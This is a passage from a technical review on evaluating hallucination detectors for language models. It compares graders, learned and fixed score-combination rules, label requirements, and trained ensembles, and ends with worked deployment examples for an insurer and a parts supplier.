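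Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders on eight detection methods, four models and four datasets, and the ranking of the methods again changed with the grader. On 450 answers, each labelled by four people, model judges agreed most closely with the human annotators. ROUGE-L recall came next when an answer had to contain every word of the reference. This measure does not penalise extra words, so a model could list several answers and get credit if one is right.

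The two studies differ on how well length alone detects errors. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, answer length did fairly well with word-overlap labels but came last with model judges. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the mean length of several answers reached 0.713 for Mistral with the judge's labels, ahead of perplexity and Eigenscore and close to semantic entropy at 0.732. Length is therefore worth including as a baseline that takes little compute, though its value seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

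Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing a grader that favors it. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* counted how often each method ranked among the top three. The lowest token probability did so 12.5% of the time with an average over several model judges and 50% of the time with its most favorable grader. For the greedy-answer score G-NLL, the share rose from 37.5% to 68.8%.

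### When the grader is a model

A model judge is usually the best automatic option, but its labels vary with the prompt, the model and the random sampling. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* recommends computing the AUROC separately with each of several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC can reach 0.04, which is larger than many differences between methods, and averaging over four judges roughly halves it.

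Judges can agree and still be wrong. In a check reported in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the judges gave identical scores to 93 of 100 answers, but similar models can share a misconception or misread an ambiguous reference in the same way. Santilli and colleagues warn of a further risk when the same model is both the judge and part of the detector. This risk would apply to the self-check P(True) if the answering model also graded the answers.

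Studies need an explicit rule for labeling refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, while Orgad and colleagues leave them out. *CHORD* (2026), which describes a detector that compares several models, counts them as non-hallucinated. If a model replies "I don't know" in all five samples, an agreement score gives that reply high confidence. This is a success under *CHORD*'s rule but a missed error under the rule in *The Illusion of Progress*. AUROCs from studies with different rules are not comparable if the model refuses often.

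### A list of checks

Four checks catch most of these problems before anyone relies on a learned rule:

1. **Split by domain.** Keep some topics entirely out of training, and keep all answers to a question in the same set. Report the results on familiar and unfamiliar topics separately. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) goes further and recommends training on one dataset and testing on another. It applies this to untrained methods with tuned constants as well, which would include the top-*n* mean and PRO.
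2. **Run a question-only baseline.** Train the same kind of classifier on embeddings of the questions from a small separate encoder, and add answer length as another baseline. If the full detector barely beats them, it has learned little about the model. Where there are several answers per question, compute the within-question AUROC too.
3. **Audit a sample of labels.** Have people grade about 200 answers chosen at random. If 10% of the labels are wrong, this sample measures the error rate with a standard error of about 2 points. Check whether the mistakes are concentrated in long answers, refusals or particular topics. If errors are rare, grade extra answers from the group labelled wrong.
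4. **Choose baselines on validation data.** Tune the fixed rules as carefully as the learned one, choose the best of them on validation questions, and use the test set once. With the normal prompt as its baseline, fusion would have appeared to win by 0.17 on ParaRel's new domains with the 8B model, when its lead over the one-word version was 0.03. The validation questions should include topics missing from training, since familiar topics would have favoured fusion for the 70B model as well, where it lost.

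## When a learned rule is worth its labels

A learned rule can pass all of these checks and still be a poor use of labelled answers, because a fixed rule might have done just as well. A fixed rule may combine the scores badly, for example by giving equal weight to a good score and a useless one, and more data won't correct that. A learned rule can find better weights, but it has to estimate them from a limited number of labelled answers, so the estimates contain errors.

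### What estimating the weights costs

Linear regression gives the cost of estimation exactly. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of *p* scores plus noise, the scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and least squares estimates the weights from *n* labelled examples. The expected squared error on a new example is then the noise variance σ² plus

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

The errors in the fitted weights have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the matrix of scores and σ² is the noise variance. For Gaussian scores with covariance Σ, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(*n* − *p* − 1). Averaging the squared error over new examples with the same covariance multiplies this by Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹ and leaves 1/(*n* − *p* − 1) for each of the *p* scores. The table shows their sum, *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1), which is the added error as a share of the noise variance.

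| Scores | 100 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 43% | 11% | 3% |

If a fixed rule's wrong shape adds error equal to a fraction *b* of the noise variance, a rule learned from *n* labels and *p* scores is better on average once *n* exceeds *p* + 1 + *p*/*b*. When *b* is 10%, the learned rule needs about 330 labels for 30 scores but fewer than 60 for five. When *b* is 2%, it needs about 1,530 labels for 30 scores and 260 for five. A nearly correct fixed rule is therefore hard to beat with a few hundred labels, unless the learned rule uses very few scores.

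These percentages are only a rough guide for hallucination detectors, because the labels are binary, the scores are bounded and often skewed, and AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, makes it easier to learn a rule from few labels. Learning is harder when errors are rare, since 300 labels contain only about 15 wrong answers if the model is wrong 5% of the time.

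The formula does not include the correlation between the scores, so a near-copy of an existing score adds the same penalty as a new signal, although it adds hardly any information. Near-copies are also risky if the questions change. If two scores have a correlation of 0.95 in the training data and become independent in use, the added error is about ten times larger, because the weights were fitted to scores that moved together.

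*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) shows the same estimation error on a much larger scale. Its detector predicts whether an answer contains anything that a source text doesn't support. A second language model, the observer, reads the source, the question and the answer, and logistic regression makes the prediction from the observer's activations. The largest observer gave 5,120 activations per answer, and the training set had 15,090 labelled answers. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training answers but only 0.801 on the test answers. Compressing the activations to 512 numbers raised the test AUROC to 0.894. The formula gives an added error of 51% for 5,120 inputs and 3.5% for 512, which is consistent with the direction of the improvement. Keeping all 5,120 inputs and regularising more strongly worked slightly better, so the number of inputs matters less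 than how tightly their weights are constrained.

### An older debate about trained combiners

Statisticians debated the same choice long before language models. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) compared fixed rules for merging the probability estimates of several classifiers, including the sum, product, maximum, minimum, median and majority vote. The sum did best, although it rests on stricter assumptions than the product. They attributed its success to its tolerance of errors in the individual estimates. Suppose three classifiers should give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, but the third gives 0.1 by mistake. The product falls by two thirds, from 0.243 to 0.081, while the average falls only from 0.70 to 0.63.

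In *The Combining Classifier: To Train or Not to Train?*, Duin (2002) considered fixed rules almost always suboptimal, but whether training a combiner helps depends on the data. If the classifiers being combined were fitted to the same examples used to train the combiner, their scores on those examples look better than they will on new ones, and the combiner learns to rely on the wrong classifiers. This affects hallucination detection whenever one of the scores comes from a trained detector.

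Economists have repeatedly found that a plain average of several forecasts predicts as well as or better than an average with fitted weights. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, and the usual explanation is error in estimating the weights. Forecasters often have only a few dozen past periods to learn from. Competing forecasts also tend to be similar in quality, so equal weights are already close to the best ones.

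Hallucination scores often differ from one another more than economic forecasts do. The next table shows how much this matters for two invented scores. Each score is normally distributed among correct answers and among wrong ones, with the same spread in both groups, and the correlation between the scores applies within each group.

| AUROC of each score | Correlation | AUROC with equal weights | AUROC with the best weights |
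|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Combining nearly identical scores doesn't help. Combining two good scores with a low correlation does, but equal weights are enough. Labels are worth collecting only in the last row, where an equal average is worse than the better score alone and the right weights correct this. Even there, the best combination is barely better than the good score, so the labels are useful mainly for identifying which score is good.

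### Trained ensembles on nine datasets

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, by Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, reports the most thorough test so far of whether such training helps. The test covered four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and nine datasets: two of math problems, two of factual questions, one of reading comprehension, two of programming tasks, and two of requests for a paragraph about a river or an edible mushroom. The detector judged each claim in these paragraphs separately, with about 32 claims per answer. Pooling the two programming datasets left eight datasets per model, or 32 settings in total.

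Ten extra samples were drawn per prompt, and each short answer received up to 19 scores based on token probabilities, agreement and the model's own ratings. Four classifiers combined the scores: a weighted average, logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees. Each setting used 25 random splits of the data, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers and the claims, while the programs were graded with test cases. On a set of 400 short answers, Gemini agreed with one human annotator on 98.8% and with the other on 96.2%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 97.5%.

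With the full training share (about 700 answers for most short-answer sets), the best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings. It tied to two decimal places in one of the remaining settings and was 0.01 lower in the other.

#### Whether the choice of ensemble used the test data

The best single score in each setting is the one with the highest AUROC on the test data. Chauhan and colleagues point out that this favours the single scores, since nobody would know the winner in advance. They do not say how they chose the best of the four ensembles, but its reported figures match the highest test results in their detailed tables, so they almost certainly used the test data for this choice too.

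Fixing the classifier in advance removes that advantage, but the single score is still the one that does best on the test data in each setting. The counts in the table below come from the published AUROCs, which have two decimals.

| Combiner | Beats best single score | Ties | Loses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 | 0.788 |
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 | 0.794 |
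| Weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 | 0.784 |
| Boosted trees | 19 | 6 | 7 | 0.781 |
| Best single score | – | – | – | 0.771 |

The conclusion still holds, though the gain from logistic regression is a modest 0.017. The gain is larger over a score that someone could have picked beforehand. On the 20 short-answer settings, the most reliable single score was the mean entailment between the answer and the samples, which averaged 0.75, while logistic regression averaged 0.81. Even this comparison slightly favours the single score, because picking entailment required looking at the results.

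The study doesn't test an equal-weight average of all the scores. Beating single scores shows that combining helps, but not that the weights had to be learned. In tests by Bakman and colleagues, a standardised average came close to the best single score and a trained linear model somewhat outperformed it, which suggests that learning adds something.

The study includes only one fixed combination, a version of CoCoA, which Chauhan and colleagues state is never the top-performing scorer. In their tables, it is the best single score in several settings, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on HotpotQA, so their statement is true only if the ensembles count as scorers. Their version also multiplies a probability by a similarity, whereas the original by Vashurin and colleagues multiplies an uncertainty by a dissimilarity. The two products can rank answers differently, so the result is weak evidence about the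 original formula.

#### How many labels the gains took

Some gains appeared with as few as 100 labelled answers. The weighted average usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 labels, logistic regression after 200 to 300 on most short-answer sets, and the tree methods after 300 to 500. With 19 scores, the regression formula gives an added error of 24% at 100 labels, 7% at 300 and 3% at 700, so most of the improvement should come early.

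But a hundred labels can contain very little information if the model is rarely wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 94% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so 100 of its answers include about six wrong ones. The full set of 1,000 includes about 60 wrong answers, and all 25 splits reuse them. The published confidence intervals describe variation between splits of the same questions, so they probably understate how much the results would change with new questions.

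The ensembles were also better calibrated. The best one had the lowest ECE in 29 of 32 settings, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. Part of this advantage comes from the labels, which were not used to recalibrate the single scores. Calibration also depends on how the ensemble combines the scores. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted average had an ECE of 0.42 and logistic regression 0.08, because a weighted average has no constant term to correct the overall level of the scores.

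#### Transfer to a related dataset

Chauhan and colleagues then trained the ensemble on one dataset and tested it on the other from the same domain, such as a second set of mathematics problems. The transferred ensemble beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of an ensemble trained on the target dataset. They again report the best of the four combiners. The choice of combiner matters more here because someone who transfers a rule usually has no labels on the new questions to help them choose.

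The paired datasets are very similar. The study doesn't include harder tests, such as training on mathematics and testing on factual questions, or training on one model's answers and testing on another's. Its models are also several generations old and all closed, so it doesn't cover hidden states. Chauhan works at CVS Health, the company behind the study and the UQLM toolkit, and the other two authors used to work there. All three hold shares in the company. They declare no relevant conflict, and a health company has little to gain from a particular AUROC, but two of them had already published in favour of such ensembles. An independent replication would be useful.

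### Why different kinds of signal matter

Another experiment on the 20 short-answer settings restricted the inputs by kind of access. The table gives the mean AUROC of the best single score and the best ensemble for each kind.

| Inputs | Best single score | Best ensemble | Settings where the ensemble won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| Text only, including ten samples | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
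| All scores | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

The six scores in the first row summarize the same list of token probabilities in different ways, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath each had an AUROC of 0.74. Training a rule to combine such scores can add almost nothing, as in the first row of the invented example. The text-only scores compare the answers by exact wording, entailment, meaning groups and sentence similarity. Under the study's definition of access, they also include the model's stated confidence.

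When a rule combines all the scores, its inputs differ in kind and quality, and the best one depends on the model. On the OpenR1 mathematics problems, the self-check P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.64 for GPT-4o, while sequence probability had 0.68 for Gemini and 0.81 for GPT-4o. No fixed set of weights suits both models, but a small labelled sample shows which score to trust.

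The experiment does not isolate the effect of variety, because the text-only ensembles also had ten more generations to draw on and the quality of the token probabilities varied between models. Ensembles of token-probability scores won in eight of ten settings with the GPT models but only three of ten with Gemini, where the individual scores were sometimes close to chance. When inputs are both weak and redundant, both problems contribute to the ensemble's failure.

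Chauhan and colleagues describe text-only ensembles as nearly as effective as full ones. This is true of the gain from training, about 0.03 for both, but text-only ensembles scored 0.032 lower in absolute terms, about as much as training added. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the text-only ensemble scored higher than the full one (0.857 against 0.822). However, those rows of the table probably come from different runs, because the best text-only score is listed as 0.828 and the best score of any kind as 0.818, which is impossible on the same data. This result is therefore not a good reason to leave out token probabilities.

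### Trained detectors across different tasks

A broader benchmark, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the answer depends on the task. It ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four open models, two Llama and two Qwen3, across 17 datasets. It compared the detectors individually and did not combine them. Trained detectors learned from 60% of each dataset's answers, and the test answers came from the same dataset, which favours training.

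SAPLMA is a trained detector that predicts errors from hidden states. The table compares its mean AUROC over the four models with that of the best untrained detector, chosen separately for each model and task after the test.

| Task | SAPLMA | Best untrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use by agents | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Answers based on retrieved text | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Question answering | 0.78 | 0.75 |
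| Scientific reasoning | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Summarisation | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.69 | 0.73 |

SAPLMA leads on four tasks and trails on four. The comparison favors the untrained detectors, because choosing the best of them in advance would require labels. Still, training on thousands of activations brought no reliable advantage even on familiar questions. A shortage of labels may have hurt the results on code, since HumanEval, one of the two programming sets, has only 164 problems, which leaves about 98 for training. GPT-4o-mini also graded all the tasks, and grading programs with a model introduces some errors that running them would avoid.

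Other trained detectors did far worse than SAPLMA. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, the ICR Probe, which follows how hidden states change from layer to layer, scored 0.61, compared with 0.81 for SAPLMA and 0.76 for perplexity, which needs neither labels nor hidden states. *OpenHalDet* concludes that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable result but does not make good results reliable. It also reports that detectors based on repeated generation consistently required the most computation, though on question answering they often did no better than ones that reuse a single generation.

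### Fusing a trained detector with other scores

Seo and colleagues recommend a neural network over the top-*n* mean when confidence scores have to be fused with other data. They base this partly on the untested claim that a network can imitate the mean, but their results do support fusion itself. On unfamiliar topics with the one-word prompt, the fused network beat the hidden-state detector in all six tests, by 0.026 on average. Its average lead over the better of the hidden-state detector and the top-*n* mean was less than 0.01.

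A developer can also fuse the signals in two steps, by training the network on hidden states alone and then combining its output with the top-*n* mean, using a plain average or a two-input logistic regression. The second step has at most two weights and a constant to estimate. Seo and colleagues did not test this approach.

Rathmayr and colleagues similarly averaged the output of their observer-based detector with that of LettuceDetect, a trained classifier that marks unsupported passages in an answer. Their test set had 2,700 answers from six models, all based on a supplied text. The F1 column uses a fixed threshold of 0.5.

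| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect alone | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Observer-based detector alone | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.9236 | 0.804 |
| Tuned average, 45% LettuceDetect | 0.9240 | 0.820 |

Tuning the weight added 0.0004 to the AUROC. The two detectors are about equally good and respond to different evidence, as in the second row of the invented example, so equal weights were enough. The F1 gain has more to do with the threshold, since changing the weight moves scores across the fixed cutoff of 0.5. When Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weight on a random half of the test set and measured F1 on the other half, 0.012 of the gain remained. Choosing a better threshold would raise F1 more directly.

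They also recorded an AUROC of 0.925 for a product of the two scores, which would make it the best rule. But when they recomputed it from the stored scores, they got 0.868, and they could not explain the difference. The lower figure is worse than that of the observer-based detector alone. These results therefore give no reason to prefer the product to an average, and on the reproducible figure the product does much worse, as the work of Kittler and colleagues would suggest.

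Rathmayr and colleagues could not simply tune the weight on the training data, because both detectors had been fitted to that data, which is the problem Duin described. They chose the weight on the test set instead, and acknowledge that a proper choice would need a third group of labelled answers.

### Choosing a rule

Finding the best single score requires labels, and Chauhan and colleagues argue that the same labels are enough to train an ensemble. This is a good argument about labelling effort, but it leaves out the computation needed to run each method. The best single score may need no extra generation, while their full ensemble needs ten samples and the model's own ratings for every answer. For long answers, it also needs 21 calls to a second model to extract and merge the claims, and then a comparison of every distinct claim with every sample, which is 320 comparisons for an answer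 with 32 claims.

The table combines labels, access, kinds of signal, expected shift and running cost. The label counts are a judgement based on the regression formula and the learning curves above. They apply when at least a fifth of the labelled answers are wrong, and rarer errors require more labels.

| Labelled answers | Access and signals | Expected shift | Extra generations per answer | Rule to try first |
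|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probabilities | Any | 0 | Sequence probability of the answer |
| None | Text only | Any | 5–10 | Agreement by meaning |
| None | Token probabilities and samples | Any | 5–10 | A fixed product such as CoCoA |
| 100 or more | One kind of signal | Small | 0–10 | The best single score, recalibrated |
| 100–300 | Two or more kinds | Small | 5–12 | Logistic regression on two to five scores |
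| 300–1,000 | Several kinds | Small | 10–12 | Logistic regression on all scores, or a random forest |
| Over 1,000 | Hidden states, or token probabilities plus the answer's text | Small | 0 | A hidden-state detector or a trained scorer such as LARS |
| Any number | Any | Large | As for the rule chosen | A fixed rule, unless a learned one wins on topics kept out of training |

The last row overrides the others, with a partial exception for long explanations. There, hidden-state detectors still beat the top-*n* mean on unfamiliar topics, though no detector did well. In every row with labels, the fixed rule should stay in the comparison because running it on the same answers takes little compute.

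#### An insurer with a closed model

Suppose a travel insurer uses a closed reasoning model that returns only text to answer 2,000 questions a day about its policies. The questions hardly change from month to month. Staff have graded 200 answers and found 50 wrong.

The insurer can measure agreement among five extra samples and ask the model to rate its answer in a separate request. This gives it two different kinds of signal to combine using 200 labels, a case where the table favors logistic regression with two inputs. By the formula, estimating two weights adds error equal to about 1% of the noise variance, which is negligible. Adding a dozen variants of agreement would raise that to about 8% and probably provide little new information.

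The insurer should keep the rating only if cross-validation shows a clear gain from it, since dropping it would save 2,000 of the 12,000 extra generations a day. With 50 wrong answers, a measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two rules would be little evidence that either is better, even on the same answers. Fitting a logistic regression to agreement alone would still be worthwhile, because it turns the score into an estimated probability of error and lets the insurer set a threshold from its costs.

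#### A parts supplier with an open model

A supplier of machine parts runs an open model on its own hardware to answer questions such as what a seal is made of. Most answers are a single word. The supplier has 5,000 graded answers and access to the model's hidden states, but it adds a new product range every month and has no time to generate several samples per question.

The supplier has enough labels to train a hidden-state detector, but they all concern old products, and many of the questions will concern new ones. The supplier should therefore train the detector on the older labelled ranges and test it on the three newest. Suppose the detector's AUROC is 0.86 on a random split but 0.71 on the newest ranges, while the fixed top-*n* mean has 0.74 on both. The top-*n* mean is then the better choice, which a random split alone would not have shown.

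Before giving up on the detector, the supplier could try a logistic regression on the top-*n* mean and the detector's output. The supplier should fit it with labels from a product range that the detector did not see in training, then compare it with the top-*n* mean on yet another range. If the combination doesn't clearly beat the top-*n* mean there, the supplier can still use its graded answers to choose *n*, and a fresh sample from each new range to reset the threshold.
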